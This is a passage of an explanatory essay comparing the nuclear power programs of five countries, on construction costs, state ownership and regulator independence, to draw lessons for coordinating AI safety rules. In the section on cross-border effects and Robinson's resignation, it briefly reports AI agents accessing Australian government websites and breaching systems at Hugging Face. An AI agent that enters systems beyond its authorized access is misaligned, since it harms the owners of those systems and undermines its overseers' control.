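# National nuclear power programs and the coordination of AI safety across countries

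## What is being compared when nuclear programs are used to think about AI safety?

A national nuclear power program consists of a country's nuclear power plants, the companies or ministries that own them, the laws that govern them and the officials who check them. France, South Korea, China, Germany and the United States all built their programs mainly on light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to carry heat away from uranium fuel. Yet the programs ended up very different. Germany closed its last power reactors in 2023, while China is building more than any other country.

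The history of national nuclear programs interests people who work on AI safety because governments are again writing separate national rules for a hazardous technology. They want to know why the nuclear programs diverged when the reactors were so similar, and which of the causes also affect the regulation of advanced AI and could keep national rules different.

### How a nuclear plant comes to exist

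A reactor splits uranium atoms, and the heat makes steam that turns a turbine. The fuel keeps giving off heat after the operators stop the chain reaction, so it still needs cooling, even if everything else has failed. If the cooling stops for long enough, the fuel melts and radioactive material may escape. Engineers therefore use several layers of protection, an approach they call defense in depth, such as spare pumps, backup generators, a steel vessel around the fuel and a thick concrete building around the vessel.

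Several organizations share the work of building such a plant. *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual American division. The reactor vendor designs and supplies the reactor and the equipment that turns its heat into steam. The architect-engineer designs the rest of the plant. A constructor manages the building work, though in many projects the architect-engineer does this too. The owner, usually an electric utility, orders and pays for the plant. Elsewhere one organization may fill several of these roles, as in France, where the utility EDF has long been its own architect-engineer.

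*Initiating Nuclear Power Programmes*, a guide for countries new to nuclear power, makes the plant's owner responsible for selecting the reactor, negotiating the contracts and managing the project, among other duties. The guide is published by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Vienna organization through which governments cooperate on civil nuclear power. According to another IAEA guide, the owner may be a state or private company, and either an existing utility or a new company with a single plant to build. The regulator is separate from all of these parties. It sets the licensing rules, examines the design and the site, and can refuse permission to build or operate. The IAEA expects the regulator to decide free of political and economic pressure, though not every country necessarily meets this standard.

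Two measures of a project recur in the literature. Construction time runs from the first pouring of concrete for the nuclear part of the plant until the plant connects to the grid. Overnight cost is what the plant would cost if the builders could finish it instantly, with no interest to pay.

Forsyth and colleagues give an example of how the roles depend on each other. A vendor sends out a component drawing that contains an error. The factory making the component finds the error and returns the drawing, and the building crews wait for the part. The owner then pays the engineers to redo the drawing, the factory for its idle time, the crews for their waiting and the lenders for the extra months of interest, although only the vendor made a mistake.

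American cost records provide two reference cases for a 1,144-megawatt reactor entering service in 1987. The case with median construction experience had an overnight cost of $2.529 billion, in 1987 dollars, and took 98 months. The case based on a small group of low-cost plants came to $1.456 billion and 72 months. The median case therefore cost nearly three quarters more, with the same type of reactor, in the same country, under the same regulator. The comparison exaggerates what good management can do, since the plants behind the cheaper case were chosen for their low cost, but it suggests that similar technology guarantees very little about the result.

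Costs also seem to depend on which roles the utility takes on itself. Among 67 American reactors, the US Energy Information Administration found that overnight costs were 35% lower for the 18 whose utility managed construction itself. Another study that Forsyth and colleagues cite also found savings when the utility managed construction, but higher costs when it acted as its own architect-engineer. These are correlations, and a utility that can manage its own construction is probably more capable to begin with.

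### Building a lot and building safely

Deployment is how much of a technology a country builds and runs, and safety is how well it avoids accidents with whatever it has. A country can run many reactors without being careless or give them up without being strict, though deployment and safety are easy to confuse.

A country's success in building and keeping nuclear reactors has not reliably matched its safety record. The Soviet Union and France both built large fleets, but the Soviet Union had the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, while France has had no accident near that scale. Germany shut down its reactors without ever having had a meltdown. Switzerland, which has only ever run a handful, had a partial meltdown in 1969 at a small experimental plant in Lucens.

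Deployment and safety affect each other. An accident can turn voters against new plants, and more plants mean more chances for something to go wrong. But a decision to close reactors is poor evidence about whether inspectors did their job while the reactors ran. Similarly, a government could restrict AI sales without making any model safer, or it could let companies sell a model as widely as they like once it passes a demanding safety check.

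### Safety is not safeguards

Nuclear safety means preventing accidents at plants and limiting the harm when one happens. Each country is responsible for the safety of its own plants. Every country with nuclear plants has its own regulator, and international bodies generally neither replace it nor exercise its powers, according to Energy Encyclopedia's *International Nuclear Organizations*. Even the main treaty in the field, the Convention on Nuclear Safety, has no provisions for verification, as the American non-profit NTI notes.

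Safeguards, by contrast, are meant to catch a country that diverts uranium or plutonium from civil use to weapons. International inspectors from the IAEA visit facilities, measure nuclear material, install seals and cameras, and compare what they find with the country's own accounts. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons, such as Germany and South Korea, must accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. The United States, France and China, which are weapon states under the treaty, admit inspectors only by voluntary agreement and at facilities they choose.

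A country can do well on safeguards and badly on safety. Japan was under full IAEA safeguards in March 2011, when a tsunami knocked out the cooling at the Fukushima Daiichi plant and three reactors melted down. The safeguards inspectors could account for the plutonium, but their job did not include checking whether the sea wall was high enough.

This matters for AI because "an IAEA for AI" is a popular proposal, and the phrase is ambiguous, since the real agency does several jobs. Its principal objective under its statute, quoted in the IAEA's *Management of Nuclear Power Plant Projects*, is to spread the benefits of civil nuclear technology more quickly and widely. An AI agency on that model would help countries use AI. The IAEA also publishes safety standards as a global reference, and an AI agency could do the same for national regulators, who would still make their own decisions. The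 IAEA's third job is safeguards inspection. AI inspectors would try to find out whether a government or company was secretly training a model it had promised not to train. People who want an international body with inspectors have this third job in mind, which is separate from preventing accidents.

Some researchers keep these things apart. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) treats the items in its title as separate institutions. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of the field, puts work on domestic safety regulation in its own category. One proposal in that category is "affirmative safety", under which a developer must show that its activities keep certain risks below a preset threshold, much as a reactor owner must make a case to the regulator. Other proposals borrow from nuclear liability law or from the systems plants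 use to report accidents and near misses. The review describes this group of writers as quite optimistic, although other scholars doubt that the nuclear model suits AI at all.

### What it would mean for countries to agree

A safety regime is the set of laws, regulator, technical rules and checks that a country uses to decide whether anyone may build and use a hazardous technology. For a reactor, the law requires a license, and the regulator grants or refuses it. A technical rule might set the number of independent cooling pumps. Inspections and tests check whether the pumps are there and work.

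The regimes of two countries can converge to different degrees, and driving provides an everyday example of each:

- **Convergence of principles** means that countries share aims. Nearly every government wants to keep drunk drivers off the road, but most American states allow 0.8 grams of alcohol per liter of blood and France ordinarily allows 0.5.
- **Convergence of requirements** means that countries share detailed technical rules. Germany's ordinary limit is also 0.5, so a driver who is legal in Strasbourg is still legal after crossing the Rhine. The German police do their own testing, however.
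- **Convergence of decisions** means that countries accept each other's approvals. A French driving license is valid in Germany, and no German examiner needs to see its holder drive. The usual name for such an arrangement is mutual recognition.

For reactors, the difference between sharing rules and sharing decisions is worth a lot of money. The World Nuclear Association estimates in *Economics of Nuclear Power* that a vendor spends about $180–240 million to support licensing one design in one country, and that regulators' fees come to about $60 million per reactor. The association represents the industry, which wants cheaper licensing, so its figures deserve some caution. Shared requirements could reduce these costs because the vendor could reuse much of its analysis, but every regulator would still do its own review. Mutual recognition could remove the repeat review, but a government would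 then have to trust a foreign regulator with its own citizens' safety.

### Why one country's AI rules affect others

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models write, program and do research, and increasingly work as agents, which carry out long tasks on computers and over the internet with little supervision. A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, make these models.

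Neighboring countries care about each other's reactor rules because fallout crosses borders. The first public sign of the Chernobyl accident came from radiation alarms at Forsmark, a Swedish plant about 1,100 kilometers away. In 2013, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia sought reassurances about Iran's nuclear plant at an IAEA board meeting. NTI notes that the plant is in an earthquake-prone area and is closer to five Arab Gulf capitals than to Tehran.

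AI models travel more easily than nuclear fallout, which thins out with distance. A copied model works just as well on the other side of the world. A company in one country sells access to customers in many others. If it publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can copy them, and thieves may copy weights it keeps private. A criminal can then misuse the model from anywhere. Harm can also cross a border without anyone intending it. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, notified the government of New South Wales that its agents had accessed a state website, the sixth Australian government site to receive such a notice, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). Strict Australian rules for Australian developers would do little about agents that a foreign company runs.

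### Robinson's call for nuclear-style protection

People who have worked inside AI companies are among those now making the comparison with nuclear power. On October 3, 2026, *The Atlantic* published an essay by David Robinson, who had recently resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years. Robinson had helped draft the company's preparedness framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities, and had overseen safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* (2026). News reports described his proposal as a call for nuclear-style "safeguards". The nuclear industry would call it a proposal for "safety", because it uses "safeguards" to refer to weapons inspections, which are unrelated to what Robinson proposed.

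Robinson objects to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, a trial-and-error method in which the company releases a system, looks for problems and strengthens its protections in response. He argues that this guarantees periodic failures, which are growing as the systems become more capable. In one of his examples, OpenAI's agents breached systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He wants AI companies to run as nuclear plants and busy airports do, with "layers of redundancy" and plans that take time to make, so that one person's mistake cannot lead to disaster. Bot Mutiny quotes him as writing that in his time at OpenAI he never met a colleague with experience of making aircraft fly safely or keeping reactors from melting down.

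OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. Constantin (2026) provides some support for this in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, reporting that the company shelved a launch that same week after the model failed its safety tests. But OpenAI used its own tests and made the decision itself. The owner of a nuclear plant does not have the final say, because the regulator can refuse the license. Robinson wants the debate to go beyond specific rules and new laws to the culture inside the companies, which is the operator's side of nuclear safety. He also concludes that stronger incentives have to come from outside, and in nuclear power much of that pressure comes from the regulator.

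Nuclear power has involved trial and error too. In the 1970s and 1980s, the American regulator ordered a series of design changes to plants already under construction, which Forsyth and colleagues list among the disruptions that hurt productivity on site. Careful planning and checking are also expensive. In cost records they cite, indirect costs such as engineering and supervision accounted for 72% of the rise in American construction costs between 1976 and 1987, and activities like regulatory reviews, inspection and testing accounted for most of the overall increase. These figures don't show how much safety the money bought, or whether countries that built faster and more cheaply went without it.

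## How far apart did the five nuclear programs end up?

In the late 1960s, it took about five years to build a reactor in Germany, the United States or France. The IAEA's *Table 14. Average Construction Time Span* gives averages of 57, 59 and 64 months, respectively, for reactors connected to the grid between 1965 and 1970. For reactors connected between 1983 and 1988, the averages were 107 months in Germany, 138 in the United States and 77 in France. South Korea, which didn't start building until the 1970s, averaged 63 months.

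The fleets themselves are now even further apart. France gets about two thirds of its electricity from nuclear plants, and Germany gets none from its own. The United States has the most reactors in the world but isn't building any, while China is building 38.

### The fleets in 2026

The World Nuclear Association's *World Nuclear Power Reactors & Uranium Requirements* lists each country's operable reactors and those under construction as of October 2026. The IAEA's *Permanent Shutdown* (2025) lists the reactors each country has permanently closed. The average construction times come from the IAEA's table for reactors connected to the grid between 1965 and 2004, which has no figures for 2001 and 2002. That table covers only five Chinese reactors, so for China we use the average that The Korea Times (2016) reported for the 28 reactors the country had completed over the previous 20 years.

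| Country | Operable | Under construction | Closed | Share of electricity, 2025 | Average construction time | A recent reactor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 94 | 0 | 41 | 17.7% | 8.5 years | Vogtle 4: about 10 years |
| China | 65 | 38 | 0 | 5.0% | 5.7 years | Zhangzhou 2: 5.2 years |
| France | 57 | 0 | 14 | 68.1% | 6.3 years | Flamanville 3: about 17 years |
| South Korea | 26 | 4 | 2 | 31.0% | 5.0 years | Shin Hanul 2: 10.5 years |
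| Germany | 0 | 0 | 33 | 0% | 6.5 years | None since 1989 |

The five programs rank differently by total output than by share of national electricity. China's reactors generated 450 terawatt-hours in 2025, more than France's 376, but China uses so much electricity that they supplied only a twentieth of it.

The counts also vary a little with the source and the date. China's regulator reported 62 operable reactors and 39 under construction in April 2026, according to *China Is on Track to Being World's Top Nuclear Energy Producer* (Lin, 2026). In June, the US Energy Information Administration used IAEA data to put the number under construction at 36. Some reactors counted as operable are not running. Four of South Korea's 26 are idle because their original licenses have expired and the regulator has not yet approved extensions.

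### How each program got there

The United States was the first of the five to build on a large scale and the first to stop. It connected 47 reactors between 1971 and 1976, but utilities placed their last orders of that era in 1978. They cancelled many projects but finished others, so new plants kept opening through the 1980s. Only three reactors have opened since 2000, according to GRS's *Nuclear energy worldwide 2026* (2026), an overview by a German nuclear safety organization. They are Watts Bar 2 in 2016 and Vogtle 3 and 4 in 2023 and 2024. Watts Bar 2 took 43 years from the start of construction to commercial operation, according to Sustainability by Numbers' *How long does it take to build a nuclear reactor?*, but construction stopped for part of that time because the government had decided it didn't need the power.

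France launched its large program in 1974. Developers built 52 reactors there between 1975 and 1990, according to CleanTechnica's *These 5 Countries Have 71% of World's Nuclear Power Capacity* (2025). IAEA records show that 49 French reactors joined the grid in the 12 years from 1977 to 1988. The pace then slowed, and after 1999 France connected no new reactors until the end of 2024, when Flamanville 3 started supplying power. Its builders had begun in 2007 and planned to finish in 2012. The government now wants six more reactors of a revised design, and a draft law would add another eight, but construction has not started on any of them.

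South Korea began by importing reactors. Construction of its first commercial reactor, Kori 1, started in 1972 to a design by the American company Westinghouse. In 1984 the country launched a program to build its own standard design, according to the American policy scholar Roger Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* Policy has changed direction several times since 2017, when President Moon Jae-in took office and announced a gradual exit from nuclear power. Yoon Suk-yeol won the 2022 election on a platform that rejected the exit, and in June 2023 his government let preliminary work resume on two reactors, Shin Hanul 3 and 4, according to an older edition of World Nuclear Association's *South Korea*. According to the 2026 edition, President Lee Jae-myung, who took office in June 2025, said that the long-term direction "must be toward renewable energy", but in January 2026 his government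 confirmed plans for two more large reactors.

China connected its first reactor in 1991 and relied heavily on imported ones until about 2005. Over the next five years it ramped up construction, building about 30 reactors of two domestically developed models. Since 2022 the government has approved around ten a year. Of the eleven reactors that started construction worldwide in 2025, nine were Chinese and two were Russian, according to World Nuclear Association's *World Nuclear Outlook Report 2026 Full Document* (2026). The International Energy Agency's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) reports that 94% of the reactors begun over the past decade had Chinese or Russian designs.

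Germany built reactors at about the same time as France, though on a smaller scale, and connected its last new ones to the grid in 1989. A 2002 law set out a gradual phase-out. The government extended the reactors' lives in 2010 and reversed that decision in 2011, after the Fukushima accident and decades of public opposition. The last three plants, Emsland, Isar 2 and Neckarwestheim II, closed on April 15, 2023.

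### The cost of 349 reactors

Researchers usually compare construction costs per kilowatt of capacity. At $2,000 per kilowatt, a 1,000-megawatt reactor has an overnight cost of $2 billion.

For years, most of the evidence on reactor construction costs came from the United States and France in the 1970s and 1980s, where costs rose as the countries built more reactors. Some researchers concluded that rising costs were inherent to the technology. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) tested that conclusion on a much larger sample. It covered overnight costs for 349 reactors in the United States, France, West Germany, South Korea, Japan, Canada and India, which is 58% of all reactors ever built, compared with 26% in the earlier studies. The paper adjusted each country's costs for inflation in its own currency and then converted them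 at 2010 exchange rates, so that changes in the dollar's value would not be mistaken for changes in reactor costs.

American construction costs rose steeply. Pielke, who uses the same data, describes an increase from roughly $1,000 per kilowatt in the 1960s to nearly $11,000 for plants completed after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, when a reactor in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Reactors under construction at the time of the accident had a median cost 2.8 times that of earlier plants and took 2.2 times as long to build. But costs varied widely. St. Lucie 2 in Florida took six years and cost $3,100 per kilowatt, according to *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, a summary published by the Breakthrough Institute, a pro-nuclear think tank where two of the authors worked.

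Costs rose much less in most of the other countries, and in South Korea they fell. Kori 1 cost about $3,500 per kilowatt, and Hanbit 5 and 6, begun in 1997, cost $1,690 per kilowatt. Lovering and her co-authors concluded that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency to become more expensive.

### What the critics objected to

Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, rejected that paper's method and conclusion. They had a stake because they had written two of the earlier studies that the paper called incomplete. They objected mainly to the use of overnight cost, which excludes interest during construction, a large part of the total cost.

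Two plants with the same overnight cost, which excludes interest, can differ greatly in total cost if one takes longer to build. Suppose each has an overnight cost of $5 billion, and the owners spend the money at a steady rate and borrow all of it at 7% a year. A plant that takes five years to build will have cost about $6 billion by the time it opens, while one that takes 15 years will have cost nearly $9 billion.

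Gilbert, Sovacool and colleagues, most of them at the University of Sussex, made the same point in *Cost Overruns and Financial Risk in the Construction of Nuclear Power Reactors*. They noted that, by Lovering's own account, interest made up an average of 46% of the upfront cost of an American reactor.

Overnight cost, which excludes interest, is a reasonable measure for Lovering's question of whether the reactors themselves had become more expensive to build, because interest rates depend on the decade and the borrower. It is a poor guide to whether a utility can afford a reactor. Leaving out interest also probably makes the differences between countries look too small, because the slowest builders pay it for longest. Including it would make the American record look even worse next to the South Korean one.

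The second complaint was about the data. Lovering took the French costs from the national audit office, which put the fleet's cost at €73 billion. Koomey and his co-authors argued that this left out €10 billion of engineering, labor and pre-operating costs, and that the total with interest was €106 billion. This is a serious gap in estimating what the French program cost, but it matters less for the comparison with the United States. Even if all of the missing €10 billion was spent on the later reactors, the French increase would still be far smaller than the American one.

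The South Korean figures are a bigger problem, because so much of the argument depends on them. They came from the country's nuclear utility, and nobody had audited them independently. Gilbert and colleagues found that the paper gave the number of South Korean reactors as 24, 25, 26 or 28 in different places, although the country had only 24 in 2014. They suspected that the utility had supplied estimates for reactors it hadn't finished.

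They were almost certainly right. According to Pielke, the data give construction times of 72 to 79 months for the newest reactors, which include Shin Hanul 2. But the paper came out in 2016, and Shin Hanul 2 didn't connect to the grid until 2023, after 126 months, according to Statista's *median construction time for reactors since 1981*. The costs listed for this group, about $1,760 to $2,060 per kilowatt, must therefore be at least partly forecasts, and the real costs may well be higher. The fall in costs up to Hanbit 5 and 6 doesn't depend on forecasts, since both reactors were running by 2002.

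South Korea's program began with an unusually expensive reactor, Kori 1. Gilbert and colleagues note that reactors begun around the world in the 1970s typically cost $1,000 to $2,000 per kilowatt, and the later South Korean reactors were at the top of that range. South Korea therefore got its costs down to roughly what other countries had once paid and, unlike the United States, kept them there.

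The Sussex group also offered its own evidence from 180 reactors in seven countries. More than 97% of them went over budget, and the median overrun was 65%. But an overrun doesn't mean that costs are rising over time. If a utility budgets $2 billion for a reactor and spends $3 billion, it has a 50% overrun, but if its previous reactor cost $4 billion, its costs are falling. The sample also included no reactors from South Korea, the most important case.

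The two sides disagreed less about Three Mile Island than the tone of their exchange suggests. Koomey and his co-authors agreed that the accident had raised costs, partly through stricter regulation, but they objected to treating it as the main cause of the industry's decline because 40% of American cancellations came before it.

The remaining disagreement was largely about how to read the same graphs. The critics pointed out that, excluding the small demonstration plants of the 1950s and early 1960s, costs rose almost everywhere from the 1970s onwards, with South Korea the only exception. Lovering and her co-authors could answer that a single exception is enough to show that the increase is not inevitable. That argument holds only if South Korea's costs really did not rise, and in 2016 the evidence for this depended on one utility's unaudited figures.

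### China as a second exception

Lovering's data did not include China. In *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) collected construction costs for Chinese plants from public sources and compared them with the American and French record. They found that overnight costs rose about tenfold in the United States and at least doubled in France between the 1960s and the 2000s, while in China they had halved by the early 2000s and have stayed roughly level since.

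If costs had already halved by the early 2000s, most of the fall came while China had only a handful of reactors and was replacing imported parts with domestic ones, before the great expansion. Building dozens more kept costs stable but didn't lower them much further. The summary on the authors' website is not quite consistent with this, however, since it has costs declining from 2000 onwards. The size of the fall also depends on which plants one compares. Pielke converts the authors' figures to 2010 dollars and gets about $5,180 per kilowatt for Daya Bay, an early plant with French technology, and about $1,300, or three quarters less, for the newest Chinese design.

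Liu and colleagues warn against comparing the dollar figures across countries, because exchange rates and inflation differ. A Chinese welder earns yuan and spends them at Chinese prices, so converting those wages into dollars makes the work look cheap, even if it took as many hours as in Georgia or Normandy. Comparing trends is therefore sounder than comparing levels, and the Chinese figure of $1,300 per kilowatt doesn't mean an American utility could build the same design at that price.

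Liu and colleagues also had to correct their French figure. When they collected their data, Flamanville 3 was unfinished, and published estimates ranged from about $4,000 to $8,600 per kilowatt. They used the lowest and meant to mark it as "more than" $4,000, but the published chart left out the symbol, as they explain on the paper's website. The French audit office has since put the cost at over $10,000 per kilowatt. The error made France look better than it should have, and describing the French increase as "at least" twofold is clearly cautious.

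A weakness of both the Chinese and South Korean data is that most of the information ultimately comes from the companies that built the plants. In China, these companies belong to the state, and Gilbert and colleagues had already mentioned concerns about the reliability of Chinese figures in their critique of Lovering.

### Which differences survive

The steep American increase is beyond serious dispute. Both sides report it, and adding interest makes it larger.

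It is also safe to say that South Korea and China avoided cost increases like the American ones for decades, even if the exact size of their savings is uncertain. The best evidence is construction time, which doesn't depend on anyone's financial accounts. Governments report these dates to the IAEA themselves, but it would be hard to pretend for years that a large power plant was running. Cost increases on the American scale would probably have come with long delays, but average construction times in China and South Korea stayed at five to six years. The size and type of the reactors don't seem to explain the gap. Sustainability by Numbers compared both with construction times worldwide and found no clear pattern.

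The French case is less settled. The fleet that France built up to the 1990s became more expensive, but far less so than the American one. Flamanville 3, France's only new reactor since then, cost more than $10,000 per kilowatt. That is in the same range as the two new Vogtle reactors, which Pielke puts at about $10,800, and Flamanville 3 took several years longer to build. France had lost whatever advantage it had in 1980 by 2010. South Korea's recent delays suggest that it may lose its advantage too, so any explanation has to account for changes within countries as well as the differences between them.

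These cost figures alone can't explain Germany's exit. Later German reactors took longer to build, and Koomey and his co-authors read Lovering's data as showing rising costs there too. That might explain why a utility wouldn't order another reactor. But the three plants that closed in 2023 had been running since the late 1980s, so the money to build them had long since been spent.

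## Did state ownership decide which countries kept building?

China and South Korea are building reactors, and France plans to build six more. In all three countries, the state owns or controls the companies that order them. Private shareholders have played a much larger part in the United States and Germany. In *The decline of civil nuclear power programs*, Lambert (2021) compares ten countries and treats state ownership as the main reason why some keep building and others don't. The thesis concludes that programs have advanced where the state owns most or all of the main nuclear company and declined where it doesn't.

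### How ownership could matter

The most obvious advantage of state ownership is cheaper borrowing. Lenders charge governments low interest because governments can raise taxes to repay them, and a state-owned utility can often borrow on nearly the same terms. Suppose a reactor has an overnight cost of €10 billion and takes ten years to build, and the owner borrows the full amount. When the plant opens, the owner will owe about €11 billion at 2% interest, or about €15 billion at 8%.

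The gap widens during repayment. If the owner repays the loan over 30 years at the same interest rate, and the 1.6-gigawatt reactor runs 90% of the time, the debt adds about €39 to the cost of each megawatt-hour in the first case and about €106 in the second. French wholesale prices have mostly stayed between €55 and €65 over the past decade, according to *Lessons From France's Nuclear Program*, a report by the American technology policy think tank ITIF. Only the first owner could cover its costs at those prices. The risk that the project fails is the same in both cases, but taxpayers bear it when the utility is state-owned.

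A national utility can also order many reactors at once. A factory can justify buying a bigger press and training more welders if it expects orders for 20 reactor vessels, but probably not if it has only one order. The utility's engineers can apply what they learn at one site to the next. Lambert reports that construction times for South Korea's first standard design fell from 5.14 to 4.19 years over the series. Private companies learn too, but much of what they learn goes unused if the next customer chooses a competitor.

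Finally, a state can absorb losses that would ruin a private company. After long delays at Olkiluoto 3, a French-designed reactor in Finland, the French government put billions into its nuclear industry so that work could continue. Westinghouse, then owned by the Japanese company Toshiba, filed for bankruptcy in 2017 after overruns on its American projects. But a utility can pass on its losses without a state owner if its customers can't switch suppliers. When France built its main fleet, regulators set electricity prices, and ITIF notes that customers had to cover EDF's financing needs.

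### Who owned the reactors

France nationalized most of its electricity industry in 1946 and created EDF to run it. A state research body, the CEA, developed the country's early reactors. For the large program of the 1970s, EDF bought from a single reactor maker, Framatome, which used an American license. The CEA took a stake in Framatome. The state sold a minority of EDF's shares in 2005 and has since bought them back. ITIF suspects that it did so partly because of the cost of Flamanville 3.

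South Korea's government controls 51% of the electricity company KEPCO, and private investors hold the rest. KEPCO owns Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power (KHNP), which owns and operates all the country's reactors. Another KEPCO subsidiary, KEPCO E&C, designs the plants.

China has several competing state nuclear groups, the largest of which are CNNC, CGN and SPIC. The central government decides how many reactors they may build and approves them in batches. In April 2025 it approved ten at once, worth over 200 billion yuan ($27 billion). Nye reports in *State-Driven Nuclear Expansion is Winning Energy Race* that the government has never cancelled a project after approving it. The groups borrow cheaply, and rebates of value-added tax account for about a tenth of the profits of representative listed nuclear companies. All five projects approved in 2025 also have private investors.

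In the United States, dozens of utilities ordered reactors, most of them owned by private investors. These utilities were usually local monopolies, and a state commission had to approve their prices. Customers paid for a reactor through their bills unless the commission judged the spending imprudent, in which case shareholders took the loss. In the 1980s, commissions refused to let utilities charge customers for billions of dollars of reactor spending. The Shoreham plant in New York cost $6 billion and never opened, because the state opposed it after large protests.

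The US government supported the nuclear industry, for instance by limiting its liability for accidents. Pietro Nivola's *The Political Economy of Nuclear Energy in the United States* (Ifri, 2004) disputes the common belief that most other advanced countries had done far more. But no federal body ordered reactors for the utilities, and none does now. ITIF's *French Lessons* describes a market in which each utility buys for its own needs, and it is hard to see who could organize a joint order.

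Germany's nuclear utilities had a mix of public and private owners. Towns and cities held large stakes in RWE, one of the main utilities, and the federal government was a major shareholder in the parent company of another, PreussenElektra, until 1987. In December 2010, three months before the Fukushima accident, the state of Baden-Württemberg agreed to buy EDF's 45% stake in a third, EnBW. EnBW still closed its Neckarwestheim II reactor, even though it was almost entirely publicly owned by then.

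### Public owners that gave up

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a corporation the American federal government has owned since 1933, could borrow cheaply and had a captive market across several states. It planned 17 reactors, more than most countries have ever built, but finished only seven. It cancelled eight between 1982 and 1984, after costs rose and electricity demand grew much more slowly than it had forecast, and later stopped work on the remaining two at Bellefonte in Alabama. Lambert lists TVA among the world's state-owned enterprises but counts the United States as a country without a state-owned nuclear enterprise.

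TVA had also wasted one of the advantages of being a single large buyer. It ordered reactors from all four American vendors, so its engineers had to learn four companies' designs.

A later American failure also had a public owner. In South Carolina, two utilities spent $9 billion on a pair of Westinghouse reactors at the Summer plant and abandoned them in 2017. Santee Cooper, which belongs to the state, owned 45% of the project, although Lambert uses it to show how exposed private companies are. A state law also let the utilities charge customers for the reactors during construction.

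When Westinghouse went bankrupt, it was building reactors of the same design at Vogtle in Georgia and V.C. Summer in South Carolina. Vogtle's owners, led by the investor-owned Georgia Power, finished their reactors with the help of about $12 billion in federal loan guarantees. The two projects had similar kinds of owners, so ownership can't explain why only Vogtle was finished.

Britain's state-owned electricity board had trouble for even longer. In 1965 it ordered Dungeness B, the first full-scale plant to use a new British type of gas-cooled reactor, but the plant didn't supply power until 1983. The board had split its orders for this type among three private consortia, each with its own version of the design. In 1979 the government announced a program of about ten light-water reactors, but the country built only one, Sizewell B.

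The end of that program does give the ownership theory some support, because the state had been willing to carry costs that private investors refused. When the government prepared to sell the electricity industry in 1989, it found that investors didn't want the nuclear plants. It took them out of the sale and paused further construction.

### Flamanville 3 and the missing orders

The French state was the majority owner of both the utility, EDF, and the reactor supplier, Areva, at Flamanville 3. EDF expected to build the reactor in 54 months for €3.3 billion. EDF says it spent €13.2 billion, while the French audit office puts the cost at €23.7 billion, including interest and the first period of operation. Cheap loans covered about half of the construction cost. Even so, the auditors expect the reactor to return less than 2%, too little to cover EDF's cost of capital.

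Common ownership didn't make EDF and Areva cooperate. ITIF describes a bitter fight over who should pay for the overruns and says the government failed to settle it. Builders started on parts of the plant before the engineers had finished designing them, and had to tear down some sections. The project went through more than 7,000 design changes. EDF inspected 148 welds in one of the main steam systems and found that 33 needed repair.

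France had lost practice since its successful years. Its skilled workforce had dispersed in the eight years since it finished its previous reactor, Civaux 2. State ownership had continued throughout, but reactor orders had stopped. The new design was also unusually complicated, so the gap in orders was not the only cause of the problems.

Comparisons across countries also give little reason to think that ownership alone makes construction fast. Japan's reactors belonged to private regional monopolies, which ordered them regularly for decades while a ministry guided the industry. By Lambert's figures, Japan is the only country that matched or beat South Korea's average construction time of about five years. India's reactors belong to a state company, yet they took 9.4 years on average, longer than the American ones. India is a special case, though, because other countries cut off nuclear trade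 with it after its 1974 weapons test.

EDF now plans to lower costs by building reactors in a series. It forecasts a cost of about €8,000 per kilowatt for the first two of its six planned reactors, at Penly in Normandy, and about €5,870 for the last two, at Bugey. EDF made these forecasts before it had finished the design, and ITIF warns that both EDF and the government have an interest in low estimates.

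State ownership by itself guarantees little. The state now owns all of EDF, but the company can't pay for the reactors alone. The government plans to lend it at least half of the construction cost, probably without interest until the plants open, and to guarantee a price of €100 per megawatt-hour for 40 years. A government could offer similar terms to a private company. But someone still has to promise orders over several decades, and a government can probably do that more easily if it owns the utility than if it has to persuade dozens of separate boards.

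### When the state supervises itself

A state that both owns reactors and judges their safety has a conflict of interest. An idle reactor costs its owner money, and the minister responsible for energy must answer for any power shortage. If the same minister appoints the utility's managers and influences the regulator, inspectors may hesitate to order a shutdown. Lambert, who favors state ownership, accepts that a regulator housed with the promoters of nuclear power may approve plants faster and check them less carefully.

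The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety requires governments to separate the regulator from any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy, but it does not require them to sell their reactors. State ownership and independent supervision can coexist, as they do at TVA, which has the same federal regulator as private utilities. In 1985, TVA shut down all five of its operating reactors over safety problems, and one of them stayed closed until 2007.

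### South Korea's forged certificates

South Korea had much weaker separation. Philip Andrews-Speed, an energy scholar at the National University of Singapore, describes a triangle of the government and two monopolies, KHNP and KEPCO E&C. The energy ministry was directly involved in managing the companies, and many of their board appointments were political. The anti-nuclear newsletter Nuclear Monitor quotes his account at length in *Nuclear corruption and the partial reform of South Korea's nuclear mafia* (2020).

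An early warning came on February 9, 2012, at the Kori 1 reactor. A worker's mistake during a test cut off the plant's power. One of the two emergency diesel generators failed to start, and the other was undergoing maintenance. The plant had no power for nearly 12 minutes and lost cooling for 11. The reactor was shut down for refueling, but its fuel still needed cooling. The plant manager did not tell the regulator for more than a month, citing the risk of losing public confidence.

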